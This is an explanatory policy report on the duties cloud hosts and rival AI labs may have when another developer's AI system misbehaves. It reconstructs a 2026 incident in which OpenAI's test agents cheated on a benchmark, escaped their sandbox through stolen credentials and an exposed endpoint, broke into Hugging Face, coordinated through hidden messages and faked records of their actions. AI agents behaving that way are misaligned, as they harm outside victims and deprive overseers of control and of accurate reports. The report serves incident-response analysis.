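# What cloud providers and rival AI labs owe when another developer's system misbehaves

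## Who the third parties are and what they can do

Companies that build advanced AI systems (developers) often rent the computers those systems run on, and they compete with a handful of other companies doing similar work. When one of these systems breaks into a stranger's server, its developer answers for it first, but other companies may be able to limit the damage. The cloud provider that owns the computers may be able to switch them off, and a rival developer may recognise the fault because its own system had it too. This report examines what those companies owe, if anything.

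A third party here is a company that did not build the misbehaving system but may be able to limit the harm. The two most important kinds are hosts and rival labs. A host, also called a cloud provider or compute provider, rents out the computers that run an AI system or something the system is using. A rival lab competes with the developer in building frontier models, which are the most capable AI models of the day.

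### Agents, incidents and loss of control

An AI agent is an AI model set up to take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to report security failures in agents, adopts a European Union definition under which an agent pursues a goal with little human instruction along the way, while an ordinary AI system carries out an isolated task. A chatbot that gives a bad answer has produced one output, which somebody still has to act on. An agent can change files and log in to other companies' services by itself, so the harm may come from a long series of steps, each harmless on its own.

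Pustozerova and colleagues start from the OECD's definition of an incident, which is any event involving an AI system in which harm occurred, whether injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. Other definitions include near misses. The wider definition is more useful here because third parties will often have to act before anyone knows how bad the situation is. In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes, or nearly causes, serious harm to people or systems outside its task.

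*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), compiled for the Associated Press, lists many possible cases of AI systems misbehaving in 2026. In May, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test of its cybersecurity skills, in one case by guessing passwords. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, though the government said it reached no personal information. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. This last case barely qualifies because the tip ended up as spam and never reached the police, but sending a false lead in a homicide inquiry is not trivial.

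Loss of control is a narrower and more alarming category. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. When deciding what outsiders should do, it helps to require both that the system acts outside its developer's control and that the developer cannot readily stop it. Much of what happened in 2026 meets only the first condition. Ortutay reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. The difficulty was noticing the break-ins, and a developer that has not noticed needs a warning more than it needs someone to shut the system down. Public usage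 of the term is looser. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The allegation has not been proved.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes adversarial cases, in which an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control, from accidental ones, such as many agents competing for resources too fast for people to intervene. It proposes something like a circuit breaker for accidents and escalating measures for adversarial systems. A host's power to stop a customer's machines resembles the circuit breaker, but it is much less certain that this would be enough against a system working to evade it.

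### From the data centre to the website

Between a model and the outside world lie several layers, and different companies may control each of them.

The bottom layer is the data centre, which is the building and its electricity, cooling and network connection. A company that runs only the building would notice little about its tenants beyond how much electricity they use. It could cut the power or the connection, but doing so could also affect other customers, because one building may serve many.

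The host rents out the chips in a data centre and may also own the building. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail what a host can see. At a minimum, it has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. It could probably use these to work out whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the job has consumed. It cannot establish finer details, such as what data went into the training, without direct access to the customer's code and data. A host could therefore know that a developer is running an enormous number of agents without knowing that one of them is guessing passwords. It is better able to stop misbehaviour than to notice it. It can restrict a customer's access, and one of the possible roles the paper lists for it is disabling an AI system that has become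 uncontrollable, such as one that copies itself from machine to machine like a computer worm.

The developer is the next layer. It can see the agent's instructions and, if it keeps and checks logs, the agent's actions. It can end a single run without affecting anything else, and it can change the model so that the behaviour does not recur. No outsider can do all of this, which is the main practical reason for giving the developer the first responsibility.

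The last group is the platforms and websites that the agent interacts with. Their operators see only what reaches their own systems, but they may see it early. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, detected and shut down an intrusion by OpenAI's models days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. An operator can block the traffic, cancel stolen passwords and fix the vulnerability, but it cannot stop the agent from trying another website.

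An incident can also involve two hosts. The first rents the developer the machines that run the model. The second rents machines to another customer, and the agent has broken into them or is using them to reach other systems. That customer may be a victim, so switching off their account could protect others but harm someone who has done nothing wrong.

Some outsiders who notice misbehavior belong to none of these layers. On 28 September, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, told the Canadian government about apparent hacking attempts on Canada's national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June. Ortutay quotes the lab as unwilling to attribute the attempts to OpenAI with confidence, although the tactics resembled activity it had previously attributed to OpenAI. A third party may therefore detect an attack without knowing whose system is behind it.

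Rival labs are also outside the chain. A rival lab cannot shut the agent down, because the agent runs on another company's account, under another company's passwords. But it may have knowledge, tools and specialist staff that can help. When competitors use the same contractor, one lab's discovery can be directly useful to the others, and the 2026 cases illustrate this. Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions on 30 July. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its own models had reached the internet and hacked a company during tests run by Irregular, a security start-up. A spokesperson for Irregular said that Meta's case involved the same problem in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular was also running the tests in which Gemini hacked three companies.

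### One company in several roles

These layers are functions, and one company may perform several of them. Anthropic's Claude became available on all three large clouds, those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, in November 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025). All three companies have also invested in Anthropic or promised to. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported in June that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic and had committed in April to invest up to $40 billion more; that Microsoft had committed $5 billion; and that Amazon had invested about $8 billion from 2023 onward, with a further $5 billion since. Amazon resells Claude to its own business customers, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years. Google also builds Gemini, so it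 is Anthropic's cloud provider, part-owner and competitor.

In a newer arrangement, the cloud provider also owns an AI lab that competes with its customer. SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, acquired the AI lab xAI, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips. According to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026), by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies.

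According to the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, including at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and SpaceX's AI business (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

A host that suspends a developer it has invested in loses revenue and may damage its investment, which gives it a motive to wait too long. If the host also sells a competing model, it may gain from the developer's trouble, which gives it a motive to act too soon or too broadly. Google has both motives. A duty on any one host to cut off a developer would also have limited effect when the model runs on several clouds, because it could keep running on the others.

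Some developers run their own data centres, so no outside host has the power to suspend their systems when they misbehave. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company should not escape oversight by labelling its computing as internal use. The problem is more serious in an incident, because there is no outside check on the developer at the hosting layer, where it would be strongest.

### Sharing, reporting and response

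"Cooperation" during an incident can mean several things, and the industry has begun to separate them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have shared safety information under a voluntary agreement since 2025. It describes all six as being "at the frontier of AI development", so on its reckoning the three big hosts are also rival labs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief of 12 May, draws the distinction this way:

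| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, mostly ahead of any event | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Back and forth among many parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

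The Frontier Model Forum has practical reasons for keeping confidential sharing separate from legally required reporting. Sharing depends on trust, and a company will say less in a confidential exchange if it expects the exchange to trigger a legal duty to report. Deadlines that require conclusions before an investigation is finished produce unreliable reports. Sending a report to an authority also doesn't ensure that anyone there can act on it.

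In the Forum's account of incident response, the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead. Outside help may come from lawyers, forensic and technical consultants, cybersecurity contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies or sector-specific bodies. The Forum describes no role for hosts or rival labs, although its own members are hosts and rival labs. It does not rule them out, since the list is illustrative and the Forum says the team will vary with the incident.

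A warning also doesn't fit neatly into the scheme. If a host sees a customer's machines attacking a hospital and calls the hospital, the call is a single urgent message to a possible victim. It is not a continuing exchange or a formal notice to an authority, and the host is not necessarily part of anyone's response team.

### Four questions and four duties

Arguments about the host in that example tend to mix up separate questions, including whether it can act, whether it is allowed to, and whether it has to. The host can close the customer's account, though it may be unable to pick out the offending agents from the thousands doing legitimate work. Whether it is allowed to act depends on the law and on its contract, in particular the acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do and lets the host respond if they do it. A contract can easily give the host the right to suspend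 a customer without obliging it to do so. Heim and colleagues argue that hosts should have legal obligations as well as ethical responsibilities, but they offer this as a concept for debate rather than a policy ready to be put into force.

In May 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself would judge what counts as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. By July Musk had promised never to cut off the company's access, according to *Elon Musk aluga servidores para a rival Anthropic* (2026), a report on the Brazilian technology site iMasters. Social media posts do not settle what a contract allows, but the change of position shows how much a provider's decisions can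 depend on one person's view of a customer. An agreed threshold would help, but in July 2025 Somani and colleagues found that the industry's safety frameworks had no clear point at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

A rival lab can rarely stop the system, and competition law may limit what it can tell a competitor. Often, it can help only if the developer gives it access to the system.

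Third parties have four possible duties. Cutting off means suspending a workload, an account or a network connection, and it falls mainly on hosts. Warning means giving specific notice to someone who can act or may be harmed, and it could fall on anyone who notices the problem. Sharing means maintaining a two-way exchange about threats and flaws before and after incidents, and it mainly concerns rival labs. Helping means lending staff, tools or computing power during an incident. It raises a problem that the other duties mostly avoid, because someone has to be in charge of the helpers and the developer may not have asked for any.

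## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: who knew what, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. ExploitGym is a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Some of its tasks were probably impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

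Three other companies were involved in the incident, though none of them built the agents. Modal Labs, a cloud platform in New York, rented computers to a customer whose program the agents took over. A company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1" runs a service for storing software files, and the agents used one of its users' accounts. JFrog makes Artifactory, a program that stores and delivers software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that the agents could get packages without free access to the internet, and the agents found a way through it.

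The most exact timings, given in UTC, are in the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how the story is told, but it also describes several occasions when its own staff could have acted sooner.

### The alerts before the break-in

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

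Artifactory crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it, so the responders took it offline and began rebuilding it. OpenAI told JFrog about the vulnerability on 6 July and resumed its own cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents had reached the internet through a different vulnerability.

The notice to JFrog followed the cybersecurity custom of privately telling a product's maker about a flaw so that it can prepare a fix. The notice was a warning about software, and JFrog could not have used it to protect Hugging Face.

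A warning about events in May might have been more useful to Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated run had used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to the internet on its hosting service. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion, and it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew in May that the agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts.

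Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says its incident response leaders did not grasp in early July how significant the agents' messages to each other were. That is plausible, but the responders already knew on 5 July that test agents had taken over a server, which was serious enough without the messages.

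### Four days in July

At 08:30 on 9 July, an agent ran code for the first time in the Modal customer's program. The program was an application for CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, and it accepted requests from the internet without requiring a password. At 18:59 the same day, agents uploaded their first file to Organization 1, using login details they had found in a public archive.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a reconstruction from the company's own logs, begins its timeline at 02:28 on 9 July, six hours before OpenAI's first confirmed use of Modal. The two companies may be counting different events as the start. Both place the early activity in the rented sandbox (a closed-off space for running code) rather than on Hugging Face's own systems.

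The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July. Somebody could have shut down the program on Modal during the roughly 44 hours before then. This might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents were also reaching the internet through other public services. But they continued to rely on the Modal program. On 12 July they used it to download a private file from Hugging Face, and that night they connected it to Hugging Face's internal network. Shutting it down even then would have closed one of their routes.

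By the end of 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions.

Hugging Face was the first of the companies to recognise that it was under attack. Its notice of Thursday 16 July dates the detection to "earlier this week" and describes the intruder moving through its systems over a weekend, which suggests that the company noticed on or soon after Monday 13 July. The improvements it announced included getting serious alerts to a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend had probably slowed its response.

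### How the two companies made the link

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not know which model powered the agents, but thought it might be either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a model that anyone could download and run. It had reported the incident to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

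On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion.

The notice did contain a hint. Hugging Face thought the attacker had built its system on tools for security research, and OpenAI had been running a large security test with agents that had already taken over one of its servers. But the notice gave no server addresses or account names that another company could have checked against its own logs. Including them might have exposed an innocent account holder or alerted the attacker, but it might also have saved several days.

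OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 on 19 July, showed agents breaking into more of the company's own research systems. When responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, they still had no reason to connect the runs to Hugging Face. They then examined the files that the agents had left in the Organization 1 account and found Hugging Face credentials.

On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel those credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

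OpenAI made the link on 20 July, 11 days after the agents first used Modal, a week after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face's public notice. This was too late to limit what the agents did to Hugging Face, but the link still helped in tracing other victims and deciding what to do with the model. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July.

OpenAI found the link about a day after its alert on 19 July. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company was looking for a connection. The evidence that confirmed the match was in an account at a third party, and neither company could have confirmed it alone.

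The table sets out each company's position. Its entries on what Modal and Organization 1 could see are inferences from the services they sell.

| Party | What it could see | What it could stop | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents' actions and messages, if it looked; alerts from its own network | The test runs and the models | Let a run continue after an alert on 27 June; told JFrog of a flaw on 6 July; wrote to Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July; began stopping the runs on 19 July; made the link on 20 July; went public on 21 July |
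| Hugging Face | Activity on its own systems, including traces of OpenAI's server and the Organization 1 account | Access to its systems, through stolen credentials or otherwise | Detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July; published a notice on 16 July; confirmed the matching credentials on 20 July |
| Modal | Probably that a customer's program was running, and some of its network traffic | The customer's program or account | Confirmed on 28 July that agents had used a customer's program; no earlier action on record |
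| Organization 1 | Probably uploads to one user's account from 9 July | The account, the leaked login and the stored files | No action of its own on record; OpenAI arranged the preservation and removal of public files after its 19 July alert |
| JFrog | Nothing directly, because OpenAI ran Artifactory itself | No running agent; it could only fix the software | Received OpenAI's first notice on 6 July; had confirmed a fix by 29 July |

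Hugging Face was also a host, because the agents passed commands and results through public datasets on its platform. Its service carried some of the attacker's traffic while the company was protecting its own machines.

### Modal's statement and other corrections

Nolan (2026) pointed out in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face named Modal at first. Reuters named it on 28 July, eight days after OpenAI had made the link, in *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), which relied on a Modal executive and two other sources.

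Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the story to Axios the same day (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). Bubna said a customer had left open an endpoint (an internet address where a program accepts requests), which anyone could have used to run code. He said, "Modal's platform was not compromised in any way."

The first reports described Modal as the second company that the agents had hacked. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face changed its account on 29 July to make clear that the agents had not broken into Modal's infrastructure. OpenAI's August report agrees with Modal on this point, but adds that the agents used the open endpoint and also exploited the customer's program to take full control of the container it ran in.

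Modal therefore has a good answer to the charge that its security failed. Modal's statement does not cover whether it could have noticed what was happening. A host can keep its customers separated from one another while somebody uses one of its rented machines to attack a third company.

OpenAI also revised its public statement. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) mentioned only Hugging Face as a victim. In an update on 28 July, it disclosed that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. The models had used one of the four accounts as a relay and another for storage, which matches the roles of Modal and Organization 1. They had only read data from the other two. OpenAI promised to continue notifying the services' owners directly, so it had apparently not finished a week after its first announcement.

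The same announcement described how the models broke into Hugging Face's servers and then stated that OpenAI's security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". According to the August report, OpenAI had caught its agents attacking OpenAI itself and learned about the attack on Hugging Face by contacting Hugging Face. Readers of the announcement could easily have concluded that OpenAI had detected both attacks. Accounts also differ on the date of OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August, gives 16 July, while the report gives 17 July.

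The number of vulnerabilities reported in JFrog's software also grew. OpenAI first mentioned one vulnerability in an unnamed product. By late July, Willison (2026) had found eight in the release notes for a new version of Artifactory, all credited to OpenAI. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* later reported nine, eight of them credited to OpenAI's researchers.

Some of the changes reflect ordinary investigative work. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends Hugging Face's cautious first notice on the ground that the company was still assessing the damage. It also warns that some data may have been taken even if investigators see no sign of mass copying in the logs they reviewed.

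Events in September supported that warning. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by outside researchers, recovered more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that the agents had stored in chains of shortened web links. The links had stayed public for over two months, and some contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face knew the agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this collection. It told the researchers that the contents duplicated material it already had and that it had cancelled the credentials in July, which limited the danger.

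The group told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI on 24 September. Three of its members had a personal reason to investigate, because they run a start-up called Parse and had learned only on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June.

### The outside review

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident: two staff members of METR, which tests the abilities and behaviour of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay the researchers but gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

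The review is good evidence about the agents but provides little about who told whom. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes Hugging Face's public notice and everything after it. The seven agreed questions covered matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment, but not how well OpenAI had investigated, whether its safeguards worked or how far the breach extended. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

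The account of the messages on 17 and 20 July comes mainly from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had hired the firm to assist its own lawyers. Hugging Face took part in the second exchange, so it could contradict a false account of it.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site instead of the planned two, and they revised their findings considerably after each return visit, when OpenAI gave them more data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their article except the general terms of the work. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted removal concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main research model. They could not run that model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly.

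The evidence was also difficult to work with. The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), with no times for individual actions. At least 7% contained passages in which an agent had faked the record of its actions. The reviewers could read only a small part of the transcripts themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. This casts more doubt on their account of the agents' motives than on the order of events, which Hugging Face's logs independently support.

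One reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have editorial independence and access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. METR itself has called for deeper access, including searches of training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would help explain why a model misbehaved, but establishing when each company learned of an attack would require their emails and security logs, and probably interviews with their staff.

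### Gaps in the record

By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server in their evidence, but it is unclear when they found it or whether they recognised it as OpenAI's. If they had it by 17 July, they could have asked about it when OpenAI messaged. Forlini could not establish whether or when Hugging Face had told the FBI, which declined to comment.

Even less is known about the hosts. Modal's statement on 28 July shows that it knew by then, but not who told it or when. The public accounts also do not show whether Modal's customer had noticed strangers running code in its program. Organization 1 remains anonymous. OpenAI does not say when it first contacted the company, and has reported no harm to it beyond the use of the one account.

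Part of OpenAI's own research environment also ran in a public cloud, whose provider has received almost no attention. On 19 July the agents used stolen credentials there to create new connections to the internet. OpenAI's description of that day does not name the provider or mention any alert from it.

It is therefore impossible to tell whether any host noticed the activity at the time. It may have looked normal, since a customer's program on Modal was running code, which is what customers rent Modal's machines for, and a user of Organization 1 appeared to be uploading files. Or a host's systems may have flagged something that nobody followed up, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June.

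## Why a company might owe anything for a system it did not build

Modal did not build the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If someone at Modal had noticed them operating in a customer's program, most people would probably say that Modal should have done something, but they might give different reasons. Some of those reasons would also apply to a rival lab or a chipmaker, and others only to Modal.

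### Five grounds of duty

A company may owe something for a system it did not build for any of five reasons. It may be able to prevent harm with little effort or expense. Its machines may have helped cause the harm. It may benefit from the activity that led to the harm. It may have promised to act. Or it may hold a position that other people rely on.

A house fire helps distinguish capacity, contribution, benefit, promise and role as grounds for responsibility. A neighbour with a garden hose has only the capacity to help. The shop that sold the faulty heater contributed to the fire, and the landlord benefited from the rent. The alarm company promised to phone for help. The fire brigade has a role, because people who expect it to come don't keep their own fire engines.

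Promise and role are the easiest grounds to confuse. A promise binds a company to do what it said, usually only towards the party it promised, while a role can bind a company that has promised nothing, because people who rely on it have stopped taking their own precautions. Any of these duties can give way to something more important. *Distributing states' duties* (Collins, 2015) uses "duty" to mean a moral reason with high weight or presumptive power, and that sense suits companies too.

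In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller asks who in particular has to help when someone is in trouble and many others could. He calls this special obligation remedial responsibility, and assigns it by looking at how each possible helper is connected to the people in need. A thesis by Dzah lists the six connections in Miller's later book on the subject. Three of them, causal, moral and outcome responsibility, are ways of having brought the situation about, so "contribution" covers them here. The other three are capacity, benefit and community, which means a tie such as shared nationality.

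Promise and role are not among Miller's six. He was mostly writing about what nations owe the world's poor, whereas companies deal with each other by contract and sell services that others come to depend on. Community is less obviously relevant to companies, but Brooks's *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* argues that shared identities other than nationality can create the same kind of tie, and suggests professions as one example. Researchers at rival labs might owe each other something on that basis.

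Miller writes that "there is no algorithm" for weighing the connections and that we have to rely on our intuitions (quoted in Brooks). This is not much help to an on-call engineer who has to decide quickly.

Iwaki draws a more practical distinction in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*. Under reparatory reasoning, those who caused a problem or gained from it must pay in proportion. Remedial reasoning starts from a problem too serious to leave alone and assigns it to someone who can solve it. In July, nobody could have worked out quickly how much of the intrusion was due to a flaw in JFrog's software, an open endpoint on Modal or a leaked password. Iwaki calls the same difficulty in global poverty the "disentanglement problem". Contribution and benefit are therefore better guides to who should pay afterwards than to who should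 act during an incident.

Contribution has some force as a reason to act while an incident is still going on. Unlike the shop, which sold the heater once, a host supplies computing power for every second of an attack. By stopping, it ends its own part in the harm as well as rescuing a stranger. Even so, contributing may not be enough to create a duty. Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts that everyone who contributes to a collective harm has special responsibilities to its victims.

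### The capacity argument

Capacity is the most demanding ground because it requires no previous connection at all. The classic statement is by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. Applied to a company that could limit an AI incident, the argument runs as follows:

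1. Serious harm is coming.
2. This company can avert it at modest cost.
3. Nobody better placed is acting.
4. A company in that position ought to act.
5. So this company must act.

The fourth premise is Singer's principle, and people who accept it for a child drowning in a pond will find it hard to reject for a company. The first three premises are factual claims, and most of the difficulty is in establishing them.

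#### Knowing enough

Unlike the person at the pond, who can see the child, a host usually sees only a customer's program running and some network traffic, which could be an attack or a legitimate security test. Suppose that one alert in twenty is genuine and that suspending the account would stop a genuine attack half the time. Suspension then prevents harm in one case out of forty, and nineteen of every twenty suspended customers have done nothing wrong. If a typical attack would cause $1 million of damage, each suspension prevents $25,000 of damage on average, so it is worthwhile only if interrupting the customer costs less than that.

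Calling the customer takes very little effort, so it is worth doing even when the chance of a problem is much lower than would justify suspension. Weak evidence can therefore create a duty to investigate or ask somebody without creating a duty to cut anyone off. The host also needs less evidence for an action it can easily reverse, such as pausing a program for ten minutes while somebody checks, than for deleting the program.

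#### Modest cost

The company most able to help may not be the one for which helping is the smallest burden. Miller makes this point with a strong swimmer who is terrified of the water, and concludes that we have to weigh effectiveness against burden before we can say who has the greater capacity. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a philosophical blog post that quotes Miller's passage, argues instead that two people who can save a drowning child equally well have the same capacity and equally strong duties, even if the water will ruin one person's work clothes.

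Singer's principle seems right when the rescuer only ruins a suit, but suspending a cloud account can harm people who had no say in the decision. If the account runs a hospital's booking system, the harm will fall on patients. Singer also offers a weaker version, which requires us to act only if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Under that version, a host could decline to shut down the hospital's bookings. Under the stronger one, it would have to compare the harm to patients with the harm from the attack, and it probably knows little about either.

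Losing some revenue to prevent serious harm is like muddying one's clothes to save a drowning child. A host can't reasonably refuse to stop an attack on a hospital because it would lose an afternoon's fees. The harder problem is repetition. A large host receives a steady stream of complaints, many of them mistaken, and has to pay people to read them, so a duty to investigate every complaint would be expensive even if each investigation were cheap.

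#### Ten companies at the pond

The developer is usually better placed to respond than any outsider, so it makes sense to contact it first. But OpenAI did not know that its agents had been inside Hugging Face until a week after the intrusion ended. Its better position made no difference during that week, and an outsider would have had to ask OpenAI to learn that it did not know.

Suppose ten outside companies have noticed the attack and any of them could stop it. Singer denies that other idle bystanders reduce anyone's obligation to the drowning child. He also rejects the argument that each person owes only a fair share, such as £5 to famine relief if £5 from everyone would be enough. He answers that this limit would hold only if everyone actually gave £5. A company likewise can't excuse itself by pointing out that nine others could have called the victim, if none of them did.

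Singer accepts that what others have done, or will predictably do, affects what remains to be done. People who give one after another can see how much more is needed, but people who give at the same time, without knowing what the others are doing, may give too much. Ten companies responding to a fast-moving incident are likely to face the same problem. Several hosts might suspend accounts when one suspension would have been enough, or all ten might assume that someone else had already acted.

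What a company owes also depends on how many companies must act. If the agents depend on one host's machines, one suspension is enough, just as one swimmer can save a drowning child. But if copies of an agent are running on ten clouds, nine suspensions may achieve little, just as a single donation doesn't end a famine. Iwaki calls this the coordination problem and proposes a democratic forum in which the people concerned would agree on who does what. That discussion couldn't happen during an incident, but companies could agree beforehand on the order in which they would act. Even without an agreement, each of the ten still has a duty to find out quickly whether anyone else is acting and to tell the others what it knows.

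#### The incentive not to look

The capacity argument is a strong reason to take easy, reversible steps but a weak one for a full suspension on thin evidence. *From Compute to Coercion*, a legal paper about harmful uses of AI that fall short of armed force, proposes that governments scale what they require of hosts to the severity and likelihood of the harm, the host's knowledge and control, the means reasonably available to it, and its leverage over the customer. The paper does not claim that private companies already have such a general duty under international law.

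Basing a duty on knowledge also gives companies a reason not to look for problems. If one host builds good monitoring and another never reads its complaints, the careful host will have more duties. Basing the duty on capacity doesn't correct this, because the host that doesn't look is less able to help. Profit and foreseeability are better grounds here. A company that profits from renting out powerful machines, which will predictably be used in some attacks, should at least be reachable and read credible reports.

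### Strangers have no general duty to rescue

The common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and some other countries, does not impose the duty Singer argues for. A stranger who could easily save the child may legally walk on. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a Pennsylvania mine operator urged a visitor to jump into a trench full of water and then watched him drown. The state's supreme court held that merely seeing the visitor in danger gave the operator a moral duty to help but no legal one.

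Some legislatures have changed the rule. Vermont can fine people up to $100 for failing to give reasonable help to someone they know is in grave danger, and Germany and France make some failures to rescue a crime. These laws mainly cover people in physical danger, so they would have little bearing on the theft of code from a company's servers.

The common-law rule has exceptions, which the *Second Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, sets out:

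- **Special relationships.** An innkeeper must help a guest, and a railway must help its passengers. Someone who takes charge of a dangerous person must also take reasonable care to control them. A host has a contract with its customer, but selling someone a service does not ordinarily put the seller in charge of them.
- **Risks one created.** If logs fall off a lorry, the driver must take reasonable care to warn the traffic behind, even if the accident was not the driver's fault. The developer of a misbehaving agent fits this exception best. A host might fit it too, once it learns that a machine it is still running has become dangerous.
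- **Undertakings begun.** Someone who starts to help must do it with reasonable care, at least if carelessness would make matters worse or if others are relying on the help. If a host tells a victim that it is dealing with an attack and then forgets, the victim may have stopped defending itself in the meantime.

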